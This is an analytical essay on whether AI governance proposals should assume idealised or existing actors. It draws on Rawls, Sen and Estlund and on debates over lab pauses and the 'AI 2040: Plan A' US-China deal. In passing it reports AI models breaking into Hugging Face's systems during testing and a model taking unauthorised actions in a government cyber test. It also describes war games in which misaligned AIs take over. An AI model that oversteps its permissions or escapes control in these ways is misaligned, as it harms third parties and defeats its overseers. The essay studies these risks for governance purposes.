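# Ideal Agents and Existing Actors in Proposals for AI Governance

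## Who a proposal assumes will carry it out

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, company policies, standards and international agreements. Much of the field consists of normative proposals, which are claims about what some actor ought to do or how people ought to arrange an institution, rather than forecasts. A typical proposal is that companies should test their models before release, or that governments should license the largest training runs. Writers differ a good deal in whom they picture carrying out a proposal. Some picture an idealised agent, an imagined actor with better motives, knowledge, abilities or circumstances than real ones have. Others start from existing actors, meaning the companies, evaluators, government bodies and groups of staff who already do AI safety work under the pressures they face.

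Writers often don't state who they assume will carry out a proposal, although this can change what the right advice is. An example is the recommendation that a developer stop training until it can make a strong safety case.

### One recommendation, three readers

The developers at issue are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four categories of argument that an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer can easily argue this about a weak model, but no longer can once the model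 becomes capable enough.

Many developers also publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which specifies the safeguards that their models' capabilities call for. Anthropic wrote the first in 2023, and OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models and review developers' claims about them.

The people who would carry out a proposal all work in the middle of a race. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors, who call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem. Every developer would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. Each may also think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should be the one to keep going.

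If the recommendation is addressed to an ideal company, that company should stop. It wants to avoid a catastrophe more than it wants revenue, it can tell a strong safety case from a weak one, it has the money to wait, and every other developer will stop on the same terms. Waiting delays whatever good its next model would have done, which is a real loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. But the delay is temporary, while a catastrophe may be permanent, and nobody else will do the dangerous thing if the ideal company stops.

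If the same company has reckless rivals, what it should do depends largely on its lead time, which is how long it could slow down before its nearest rival overtakes it. If the safety case takes six months to build and the lead is nine months, the company should stop, build the case and resume. If the case takes three years, stopping means that a rival trains the dangerous model instead.

That does not settle the matter in favour of carrying on. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rival would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 per cent if left in front, and that the careful company's own model, trained without a safety case, would cause one with a probability of 5 per cent. If the careful company carries on, the world faces both risks. Carrying on therefore lowers the total only if the careful company, by staying in front, brings the rival's risk below about 16 per cent (0.05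 + 0.95 × 0.158 is roughly 0.20). It might do that by publishing safety methods that the rival adopts, or by using evidence from its own models to persuade a government to act. It might also frighten the rival into hurrying, which would raise the rival's risk.

Advice for a company in this position therefore tends to be conditional. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, he recommends resuming, as slowly as possible without losing the race.

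Real companies have followed the recommendation in part. During an internal test, several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August 2026, after this incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. That hold comes closest to the recommendation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

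In November Anthropic went a little further, delaying the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, this time without an incident prompting it. Smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). So companies with rivals can pause some training for a few weeks. But two summer pauses that fell close together are weak evidence of whether either company would pause for a year while the other kept training.

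Finally, the recommendation gives no advice to a few worried employees of a careless company, even if they fully agree that their employer ought to follow it. They cannot stop the training, and if they refuse to work on it, colleagues will take over. They could use guidance on monitoring that takes few resources and does not slow anyone else down, on collecting evidence of danger that outsiders will understand, and on when to go to the board, a regulator or the press. Writing a safety case may even be a poor use of their time, since showing that the case fails achieves little unless somebody with authority will act on the result.

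Employees of frontier developers have tried some of these things. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said the company was trying its best. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Because the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the statement is better evidence about the careful company with rivals than about staff whom nobody listens to. It cites the same pressure as the cause, which is that no company or country wants to slow down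 alone.

### Rawls on ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have debated a similar gap for decades, mostly in work on justice. John Rawls introduced the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory works out the principles of a perfectly just society under two main assumptions. The first is full compliance, meaning that everyone, or nearly everyone, accepts the principles and follows them. The second is favourable conditions, meaning that the society does not face economic, technological or cultural hardships so severe that it could not live by the principles even if it tried. Non-ideal theory deals with what to do when people do not comply or conditions are bad. Applied to AI, ideal theory is reasoning about what is right on the assumption that every developer and government complies and conditions are favourable, while non-ideal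 theory drops that assumption.

Even in his ideal theory, Rawls held fixed the general facts of human life, such as people's response to material incentives, and rejected any principle that could not remain stable given those facts. The citizens of his just society follow the rules but are not saints. A comparable AI proposal would let companies keep seeking profit and assume only that they all obey the same safety rules, though many actual proposals ask more of them.

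In a later book, *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls divided the non-ideal problems between states into those of outlaw states, which refuse to comply with reasonable rules, and those of burdened societies, which would comply but lack the wealth, skills or institutions to do so. Reckless developers resemble outlaw states, and a well-meaning evaluator with too few staff to check a safety case resembles a burdened society. Pressure may change a reckless developer's behavior, but it does nothing for an evaluator who needs money and people.

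Rawls held that ideal theory had to come first because the more urgent questions could be grasped systematically only on that basis. Critics including the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Charles Mills have disputed this since the mid-2000s. Sen wanted to compare the available options, and Mills thought ideal theory served as ideology.

### Four things a proposal can idealise

Full compliance and favourable conditions are assumptions about the world around the agent. AI proposals often idealise the agent too, giving it better motives, or more knowledge and ability, than any real agent has. A writer can idealise compliance, conditions, motives or capability while being fairly realistic about the other three.

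The most obvious assumption is about motives. A writer who advises "the company" on how to avoid catastrophe usually assumes that the company puts avoiding it ahead of any conflicting goal. The evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic is mixed. Nolan describes the two competing to look more attuned to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points out that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits while its own leaders were calling for restraint. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company's chief scientist and its lobbyists may want different things. But a writer who relies on a company's wish for safety ought to say who in the company has that wish and whether they can overrule the others.

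Knowledge and abilities matter even when motives are good. The rule about safety cases assumes a developer that can see what its models are doing. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own internal testing. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not applied its monitoring to all of the training and other model runs in which models could use tools. A developer with perfect motives that knew the stopping rule well could have failed in the same way, because nobody there knew that there was anything to stop.

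The three readings of the recommendation differ most sharply on whether other actors will comply. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause some of their training. Lawfare treats the letter as an example of how little exhortation achieves when developers are racing each other. Some proposals idealise compliance by some actors but not by others. UA.News reports that Amodei wants Congress to write pacing rules into law because he thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. This is much more realistic than assuming that American companies will comply on their own, but American law does not bind Chinese developers. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, assumes that China would not comply. In September 2026 he said of pausing, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

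The circumstances a proposal assumes include time, money and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and a writer who assumes a rich and unhurried developer can ignore this. Time is harder to ignore. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Lifland reads the essay as implying that the right choices could make the risk very small with a slowdown inside the United States alone, though Amodei never states this outright. Lifland thinks that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The two may want much the same thing from a good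 developer, but they disagree about how many years the work needs and how many are available, and better motives would not resolve that disagreement.

The ideal company has all four advantages: good motives, knowledge, time and the compliance of others. The careful company with reckless rivals lacks their compliance and so loses much of its time. The worried employees have the motives and some knowledge, but little else. When a proposal fails, sorting it this way shows what went wrong. For example, better staff training would help a developer that cannot recognise a weak safety case, but not one that does not care.

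### Leaving facts out and assuming false ones

All general advice simplifies, and that alone is not an objection to it. In a 1987 paper, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished two ways of simplifying. Abstraction leaves facts out without denying them, while idealisation attributes to people or institutions features they do not have.

The advice "A developer should have an outside evaluator test a model before releasing it" is an abstraction. It omits the developer's country, size and ownership but contradicts none of these facts, so it applies equally to a large listed company and a start-up. The claim "Outside evaluators will find any dangerous capability, so a model that passes their tests is safe to release" is an idealisation. Real evaluators cannot guarantee this, and sometimes the test itself goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised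 actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator. According to Anthropic's account, which Nolan summarises, the model began with the belief that its surroundings were simulated and kept it after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

A conclusion based on an abstraction applies to real cases as long as the omitted details do not affect it, but a conclusion based on an idealisation holds for the imagined case and needs a further argument to show that it applies to a real one.

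An abstraction can easily become a false assumption without anyone noticing. "A developer should stop training until it can make a strong safety case" looks like an abstraction because it does not mention rivals. But if the argument for it is that stopping will prevent a dangerous model from existing, it works only if nobody else builds the model, so it falsely assumes that there are no rivals. The advice to have a model tested before release mostly holds even when there are rivals, because a test takes a developer far less time than an open-ended stop.

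O'Neill was especially worried by idealisations that pass for abstractions. Theories built on them seem to apply to everybody but leave out anyone who does not match the ideal. In the example, the people left out are the handful of employees, who can search the whole literature on what "developers" should do and find very little addressed to them.

### Ideal governance in Dafoe's 2018 agenda

The ideal became a distinct research topic in AI governance in August 2018, when *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the young field into three clusters of research. One would cover the technical landscape, including what AI could do, how fast it was progressing and how hard it was to make safe. Another, AI politics, would cover how firms, governments, researchers and publics compete and cooperate. Allan Dafoe called the third AI ideal governance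 and posed its central question, "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?"

Dafoe placed research on the race between developers under politics. He argued that actors who stand to gain a great deal from being ahead will come under pressure to take too little care, and asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He also listed conditions that would make international cooperation more likely, such as quick and public verification of compliance, and thought AI looked unpromising on several of them. One reason he gave for hope was that China and the West were relatively cooperative compared with the parties to other arms races. Eight years later, a US Treasury Secretary cited China as the reason no pause was possible, which shows that an assumption about favourable conditions can be fair when written and badly out of date within the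 decade.

Dafoe gave two reasons for studying an ideal. People steer better if they have worked out what they are trying to achieve, and rivals cooperate more readily if they share an appealing vision. He also expected the results to be useful immediately. An AI company or a coalition of countries already has to write down whose interests it serves and assure members and outsiders that it will keep to that, and a world body would one day face much the same task with higher stakes. Some commitments are easier to make early. People may agree to share the wealth from AI while they do not yet know who will own it, but the eventual owners may refuse.

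Dafoe wanted proposals that powerful stakeholders would have an incentive to accept and that would stay politically stable once in place. This is close to Rawls's position, which assumes that people cooperate but still takes their self-interest into account. Dafoe largely left open how to get from the present to this ideal, which he described as a problem of sequencing. He also wrote that the cluster was the least developed of the three, both in his agenda and among the people then working on AI governance. It takes up four of the document's 53 pages.

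Dafoe's agenda defines AI governance as trying to maximise the odds that the people who build and use advanced AI have the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" they need to do so for everyone's benefit. This is nearly a list of what ideal agents have and existing ones lack. On this definition, much of the work of governance is to give existing actors these things, and a proposal that assumes they already have them leaves that work out.

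Later surveys did not all keep Dafoe's division. *Advanced AI governance*, a long literature review, sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and prescriptive work that sets priorities and makes concrete proposals. Ideal governance is not one of the three headings. The options part maps actors, the levers each of them holds, and ways to influence how they use those levers. The prescriptive part builds on some view of those options, so in this scheme a writer finds out who could act before deciding what anyone should do. The review also found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals.

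## Arguments for starting from an ideal

Dafoe's two reasons for studying an ideal were practical. Political philosophers have made the case more carefully, with several independent arguments. The best known is about planning, another is about criticism, and a third is about whether a demand can be correct when almost nobody will meet it.

### Steps need a target

Rawls gave the planning argument briefly in *The Law of Peoples*. He wrote that non-ideal theory asks how people might work towards the long-term goal in gradual steps, and that it looks for policies that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. The philosopher A. John Simmons developed the argument in a 2010 article, *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*.

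1. Under bad conditions, people should judge a policy by whether it moves them towards a just arrangement overall, as well as by the harm it relieves at once.
2. That depends on what the policy makes easier or harder later. A reform can relieve one injustice now and entrench a larger one.
3. Nobody can tell whether a policy leads towards a just arrangement without some account of what that arrangement is.
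4. So people need an ideal before they can choose well among the available steps.

Simmons read Rawls's three tests strictly. A policy is effective only if it helps to reach the final goal, so a policy that reduces one injustice fails if it blocks further progress towards that goal. Permissibility rules out reaching the goal by wronging people, and political possibility limits the programme to what actual institutions could do. He used this reading against Sen, who holds that people can compare two options without knowing the best one. Simmons replied that it hardly matters which of two lower peaks is higher if only one lies on a path to the summit.

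The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which looks sensible as a way to slow a rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, described a hidden drawback in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Weak enforcement encourages smuggling, so even the Chinese government doesn't know where all its chips are. If both governments later wanted a slowdown, China could not prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. An official who only wants to stay ahead has no reason to consider this drawback, but it is serious for one who hopes for a verified agreement.

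To see the harm in smuggling, the official in this example needs only a rough target, such as an agreement that both sides can check. The official doesn't need to know who should own AI in the long run or how to share the proceeds. The third premise therefore supports describing the ideal only in as much detail as the next choice requires, which may be far less than a full theory of good AI governance. But if the target is wrong, the steps chosen to reach it will be wrong too.

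### A standard to criticise by

To call an actor's conduct a failure, a critic needs a standard that the conduct falls short of. If that standard is what similar actors usually do, a failing they all share will look normal. Frontier developers probably do share some serious failings, so the critic needs a standard from outside current practice. A description of what a careful developer would do can supply one.

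Security is a good example. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo and the host, Luisa Rodriguez, discuss a level of protection that would keep a hostile state from stealing a company's models. No leading developer has reached it. A ranking of developers by security would still place one of them first, and readers might assume that developer is secure.

An ideal can also provide a standard for judging openness. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare in August 2026 that OpenAI was releasing the details a few at a time. He was comparing OpenAI with a world in which outsiders could see the whole incident for themselves. In an industry that guards its research, a company that releases anything may look forthcoming compared with its peers.

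However, this argument shows only that a critic needs a standard that does not depend on what companies usually do, and that standard need not be an ideal. A critic could have condemned the Hugging Face intrusion by appealing to a minimal duty, such as keeping one's models out of other people's computers, to a company's own published promises, or to the norms of aviation. Also, if every developer falls far short of a very high ideal, a critic who looks only at the shortfall may stop noticing that one developer is much more careful than another, which is what a regulator or a job applicant most needs to know.

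### When people are unlikely to comply

The philosopher David Estlund defends ideals from a different direction. Many people dismiss a demanding proposal by pointing out that nobody will go along with it. In a 2011 article on human nature and political philosophy, and later in the book *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund argues that this is not a refutation:

1. A requirement fails if the people it applies to are unable to meet it.
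2. People may be very unlikely to do something that they are perfectly able to do, because they don't want to.
3. Not wanting to do what one ought to do does not cancel the duty.
4. So the fact that people are unlikely to meet a requirement does not, by itself, show that the requirement is mistaken.

Estlund imagines Bill, who pleads that he has no duty to be less selfish because he is very selfish. Hardly anyone would accept this. Estlund then imagines a long line of people behind Bill, all with the same plea, and thinks the length of the line makes no difference. If selfishness does not excuse one person, he argues, the selfishness of most people does not excuse humanity.

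The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and it can be hard to say whether a company under competitive pressure cannot stop or merely will not. Estlund also limits his conclusion in a way that matters for advice. Even if people ought to both build an institution and comply with its rules, it does not follow that they ought to build it if they will not comply, since an institution that works well with compliance may do harm without it.

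Scott Bessent's remark that America can't pause because the Chinese won't shows why the distinction is needed. Under Estlund's argument, the United States and China could have a duty to pause together, whatever either is likely to do. But that does not show that the United States ought to pause alone, so the argument doesn't tell Bessent what the United States should do now if China won't pause. Some philosophers accept this limit. G. A. Cohen held that political philosophy is about what people should think, even where that makes no difference to what they do. AI governance proposals, however, are usually meant to guide action.

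### Gillis on ideal AI governance

A few years after Dafoe's 2018 agenda, Rory Gillis defended its neglected cluster, ideal governance, against the charges that ideal theories of AI governance are dangerous, discouraging, and useless for action. A researcher in this tradition might ask what an AI lab truly committed to safety would write in its constitution, while others would begin with the lab's present incentives.

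The charge that utopian ideals are dangerous has two parts. The first, which Gillis takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that any blueprint forces very different people into a single way of life. Gillis answers that a plan for institutions need not say how individuals should live, and that some utopias consist mainly of freedom. When the writer Holden Karnofsky polled readers on several imagined utopias, a freedom-based one did much better than its less liberal alternatives. The second part, which goes back to Karl Popper, is that utopian goals lead people to excuse suffering on the way. Gillis replies that people can revise an ideal when they think of something better, provided they keep examining it openly. This reply depends largely on that condition, since Popper was criticizing movements that had stopped examining their ideals.

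Gillis grants that a distant ideal may make the present look hopeless, and that warnings of extinction may motivate more people because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. He answers that different people respond to different things, and cites the visions of the future that inspired Silicon Valley founders. This evidence is thin, because founders who had grand visions and failed are harder to find, and civil servants may not be motivated by the same things as founders.

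Gillis argues best against the objection that starting from an ideal is useless. In 2021 the World Economic Forum described six possible economic futures with AI, including one in which machines do the dull work and people keep the fulfilling jobs, and another in which machines do everything and people enjoy their leisure. The choice of ideal affects policy now, because a government that prefers the first has reason to encourage AI that works alongside people, while one that prefers the second has more reason to prepare something like a universal basic income. Some object that nobody can predict AI well enough to plan for it. Gillis replies that planners learn what they value even when they never use the plan.

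Gillis almost entirely conceded that an ideal that sounds weird may be ineffective. A reader pressed him on this, writing that nearly every detailed account of a world with advanced AI will sound strange, just as a secular democracy with mass literacy would have baffled a mediaeval courtier. AI safety already struggles for respectability, and officials who read about digital minds and space colonies may disregard the rest.

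The AI Futures Project has since run something like a test of this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a forecast that ends in human extinction or a small group's permanent grip on power, reached Vice President JD Vance. A strange document can therefore reach high office, though officials may not act on it. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the group's next scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group moved the auctions for distributing galaxies out of the main text so as not to put off Washington readers. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a thread* still judged much of the piece too "out there" for policymakers. Kokotajlo has said that part of him wishes the team had left the ending out.

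### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed ideal written for AI governance. Its six authors, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, recommend the scenario rather than predict it, but they consider it "plausible enough to aim for". It tells a story year by year. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, the winner makes a deal with China in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040. Left alone, developers in the story would have built it in 2030.

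The president in the story also has other plans to choose from. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Plan C is to spend the few months of American lead on safety, and Plan B adds sabotage or other pressure to slow China down. Plan S is to shut everything down. (Greenblatt has used a similar set of letters elsewhere for differently defined plans.)

One of Plan A's four principles is to gain time. The two governments ban runaway progress driven by AIs that do AI research, or an "intelligence explosion". Development continues at a slower pace, with a halt of about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up. It halts again in the mid-2030s, when AIs are roughly as good as the best human experts. Companies keep these AIs under heavy guard and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If the AIs don't solve alignment, the halt can continue indefinitely.

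Another principle is total research transparency. Operators of data centres that train models publish what they are doing there, including training methods, while data centres that serve customers stay private. Outsiders can then spot unsafe practices and check whether a company is secretly training a chatbot to favour a political candidate.

Broad diffusion follows largely from preventing anyone from racing ahead and letting everyone read the research. Under those conditions, companies in several countries will catch up, and no single company or government will have the only army of capable AIs.

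The last principle, reversibility, deals with a problem that the others create. After some years under the deal, the world would have far more computing power, so a renewed race would go faster. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times the computing power makes research three times faster. The proposal would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres with built-in kill switches. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

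Alexander explains how the two sides could check on each other without trusting each other. Only a few companies can design or make AI chips, so inspectors at those companies can follow every new chip to a licensed data centre. Sales records and the size of existing data centres should let them find about 98.5 per cent of the chips already in use. The authors assume that a cheating government hides the rest, and calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. They don't want the slowdown to last much longer than that, partly because of this estimate and partly because arms control agreements tend to break down.

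### What the authors expect to go wrong

Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to the summary published with Kokotajlo's interview. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent, perhaps for a narrower version of the plan. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 per cent after the Hugging Face incident.

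Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted the plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system in good faith, probably in the early years, and the second most likely is that the deal breaks down. He prefers these odds because he believes people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions.

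A rough calculation shows why someone might work for a plan that is so unlikely to be adopted. If "more likely than not" is taken to mean 55 per cent, and loss of control counts as catastrophe, adopting Plan A lowers the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points. Campaigners who raise the chance of adoption by one percentage point therefore lower the overall risk by 0.4 points. Few other projects could lower it as much, if these numbers are roughly right.

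There is some reason to doubt the 15 per cent figure. Friedman reports that the proposal's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose that only half of those cases end in a renewed race, with the same 55 per cent risk. They would contribute about 13 points, leaving only about 2 for the regulators' mistakes that Kokotajlo fears more. He does expect a world that had tried the deal to be somewhat better prepared for a race than today's, but it would have to be much better prepared for the figures to fit. The mismatch may also arise because the figures come from different people with different assumptions.

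The group has also tested the plan in war games. It has run about 100 exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AIs, and perhaps ten of them began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Those went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In about two games, players limited computing power without requiring transparency. Alignment research stalled for years, a new American administration let the companies go ahead, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were obedient and the American president used them to become a dictator. These games are useful for finding ways that a plan can fail. They are weak evidence of whether it would succeed, because there were few of them, the plan's own authors ran them, and they began after the hardest part, getting both countries interested in a deal.

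### Who has to be better than they are

The scenario idealises the American government. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". In Alexander's account, America has unusual foresight and determination and makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when doing so benefits them.

In the story, China acts out of ordinary self-interest. Its leaders agree because they are losing and prefer an enforced tie to defeat. The companies still want profits and compete, and the inspections exist so that nobody has to rely on their goodwill. The story even includes some selfishness that its authors dislike, with Americans receiving a larger share of the income from AI than foreigners do. Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run, but the team thought unequal shares were more likely.

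The plan is fairly realistic about whether rivals can be trusted but very optimistic about one government's motives. Friedman thinks it idealises both countries more than it acknowledges, because it also gives them abilities they lack. It assumes that America can direct industry as quickly as China, although Congress, the courts and private owners would all have a say. It also assumes that China will tolerate audits and disclosure as America does, although secrecy protects the Party's power. He also doubts that understanding the danger will make Chinese leaders want the deal, since they might still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control.

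Kokotajlo partly agrees about the present. He thinks China's leaders probably do not take loss of control seriously and believe that time is on their side, in which case they have little reason to sign. He expects them to change their minds when they see that they can't catch up. The plan depends on this forecast about existing people as much as on the idealised president.

Friedman and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether the means of verification exist. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule. Kokotajlo replies that the deal could begin without new technology, because inspectors could visit data centres and confirm that the chips are switched off. That would work, but it would also cut off service to customers. Kokotajlo estimates that developing better hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and says a crash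 programme could have the new data centres ready in six to eighteen months. Friedman's worry about unprepared officials is harder to resolve with money.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and complains when it sees something alarming abroad. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply, objects that the deal is incomplete because it has detailed rules for seeing what everyone is doing but no procedure for settling disputes about it. Kokotajlo describes the early years as a messy process of arguing case by case. He calls this realism and compares it with the daily dealings between American and Soviet staff during the Second World War. It is odd for an ideal plan to turn to realism here, since a dispute over what counts as safe could end the agreement.

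Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo accepted some of the blame. His rule of thumb is to read the main recommendations as recommendations and everything else as predictions of what would follow. The confusion matters more than most faults of presentation for anyone using the plan as a target, because a reader who takes the lower payments to foreigners as a goal will aim at something the authors do not want.

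### The wish list and its alternatives

Alexander calls Plan A "a wish list". Friedman objects to it for that reason, arguing that authors who say they are stress-testing a policy cannot simply stipulate the political change it needs. He is right about the president. The scenario gives no evidence that an American government would choose Plan A, and its authors acknowledge this by giving it low odds.

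Kokotajlo's defence is close to Estlund's. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that it is still good to recommend what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. But his team did rule out demands that nobody would accept, such as "do everything we say forever", and then chose what they thought best among the options they could imagine a government taking. They treated political possibility as a requirement, as Rawls and Simmons do, but did not favour options for being more likely. Kokotajlo thinks research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. Some of his co-authors would have settled for ordinary audits, but he argued for keeping transparency because he does not trust the auditors.

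The team also asks critics what they would do instead. Alexander wants anyone who opposes the plan to say what the government will do in a crisis and whether that would turn out better. He suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard and judging any politician's proposal by whether it leads to an outcome at least as good. Kokotajlo responds similarly to people who expect to muddle through, since he regards *AI 2027* as a picture of muddling through.

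This is a fair demand, but it has to apply to both sides. The economist Harold Demsetz objected to comparing a flawed real institution with a perfect imaginary one, and comparing a race as it would really go with Plan A as written comes close to that. It would be better to compare the race with Plan A as governments would actually carry it out, with late inspections and a hostile Congress. Greenblatt thinks the plan would still work fairly well under those conditions, because verification and strong transparency provide most of the benefit even when governments do the rest badly.

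Some critics of Plan A have proposed alternatives. Friedman would begin with advance notice of large projects, limited inspection of declared civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and conditional relief from export controls. He treats Plan A as a distant target, accepting something like its goal but disputing how soon anyone could reach it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the goal. He thinks alignment research under Plan A would probably converge on wrong answers, and hopes that trying it would persuade leaders to move to a full shutdown. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project allowed that a shutdown might be better than Plan A, but its main worry is that such an agreement would not last.

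### Regulating at home first

Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo changed his mind about the order of events. In the scenario, the United States takes no major steps on regulation until the deal with China. He told 80,000 Hours and Lawfare that he now wishes the team had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. Ngo had argued that the original framing conceded too much by accepting that Americans would refuse to regulate AI unless China did too, when much of the public already wants regulation regardless.

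Kokotajlo came to think the new sequence was both more likely and wiser. In his view, Chinese officials will take an American offer more seriously if the United States has already made sacrifices at home. The benefits also begin immediately, which matters if a breakthrough comes during negotiations. He accepts that China might catch up slightly, but expects the effect to be small because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow them too.

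He offered one concrete measure, which he said he had not worked out in detail. Leading companies now use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training. A rule could limit that to 20 per cent, leaving the rest for serving customers, which he guesses would slow progress by a quarter to a half. Officials could enforce the limit without much expertise. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with tentative proposals for domestic regulation, a week after the employees' open letter on pacing. Lifland later advised the same order of steps, pausing first and negotiating afterwards.

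This need not trouble a defender of ideals, because the goal stayed the same and only the first step changed. Still, the team had spent most of a year working out a deal between two governments, and it was mostly other people's comments that drew Kokotajlo's attention to the regulation that many American voters already wanted.

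## Arguments for starting from existing conditions

Critics of ideal theory argue that people who begin from a distant goal often overlook what they could do with the institutions they already have. They could cite the AI Futures Project, which came late to domestic regulation, as an example. Apart from this argument, the critics have little in common. Amartya Sen wanted philosophers to get better at comparing real options. Charles Mills, who wrote mostly about race, asked whose interests ideal theory served. Harold Demsetz, an economist, thought that critics of markets judged them by an unfair standard. Gerald Gaus, a liberal philosopher, doubted that anyone could see very far ahead.

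### Choosing between two options

Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, objected to philosophers who describe a perfectly just society and classify all others simply as unjust. He compared the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country if it insured them all but solved none of its other problems. Neither is perfectly just, but the country with insurance is plainly better, and nobody needs a theory of perfect justice to see this. Eighteenth-century campaigners against slavery did not need such a theory either.

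Sen argues that comparing two things generally requires knowing only about those two. A geographer can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both. Knowing the ideal would also not be enough to rank real arrangements, because they fall short of it in different respects and by different amounts, and a description of the ideal includes no weights for adding up the shortfalls. Suppose one AI developer publishes all its safety tests but guards its models badly, while another has excellent security and publishes nothing. An ideal developer would do both things well. To work out which developer is closer to that ideal, a regulator has to decide how much weak security matters compared with secrecy, and it can then rank the two without referring to the ideal.

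Sen also thought that people could act on an incomplete ranking. Two governments that disagree about who should own AI or whether to slow it down may still both prefer having a crisis hotline to having none. Friedman's alternative to Plan A consists mostly of steps like this.

*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objects that harder comparisons do rely on principles from ideal theory. People also need such principles to answer someone who denies that a situation is unjust at all. In AI governance, a hard comparison might be between a licensing scheme that makes accidents less likely but leaves two companies in control of the most capable models and one that spreads control widely but makes accidents more likely. Some people would see nothing wrong with control by two companies.

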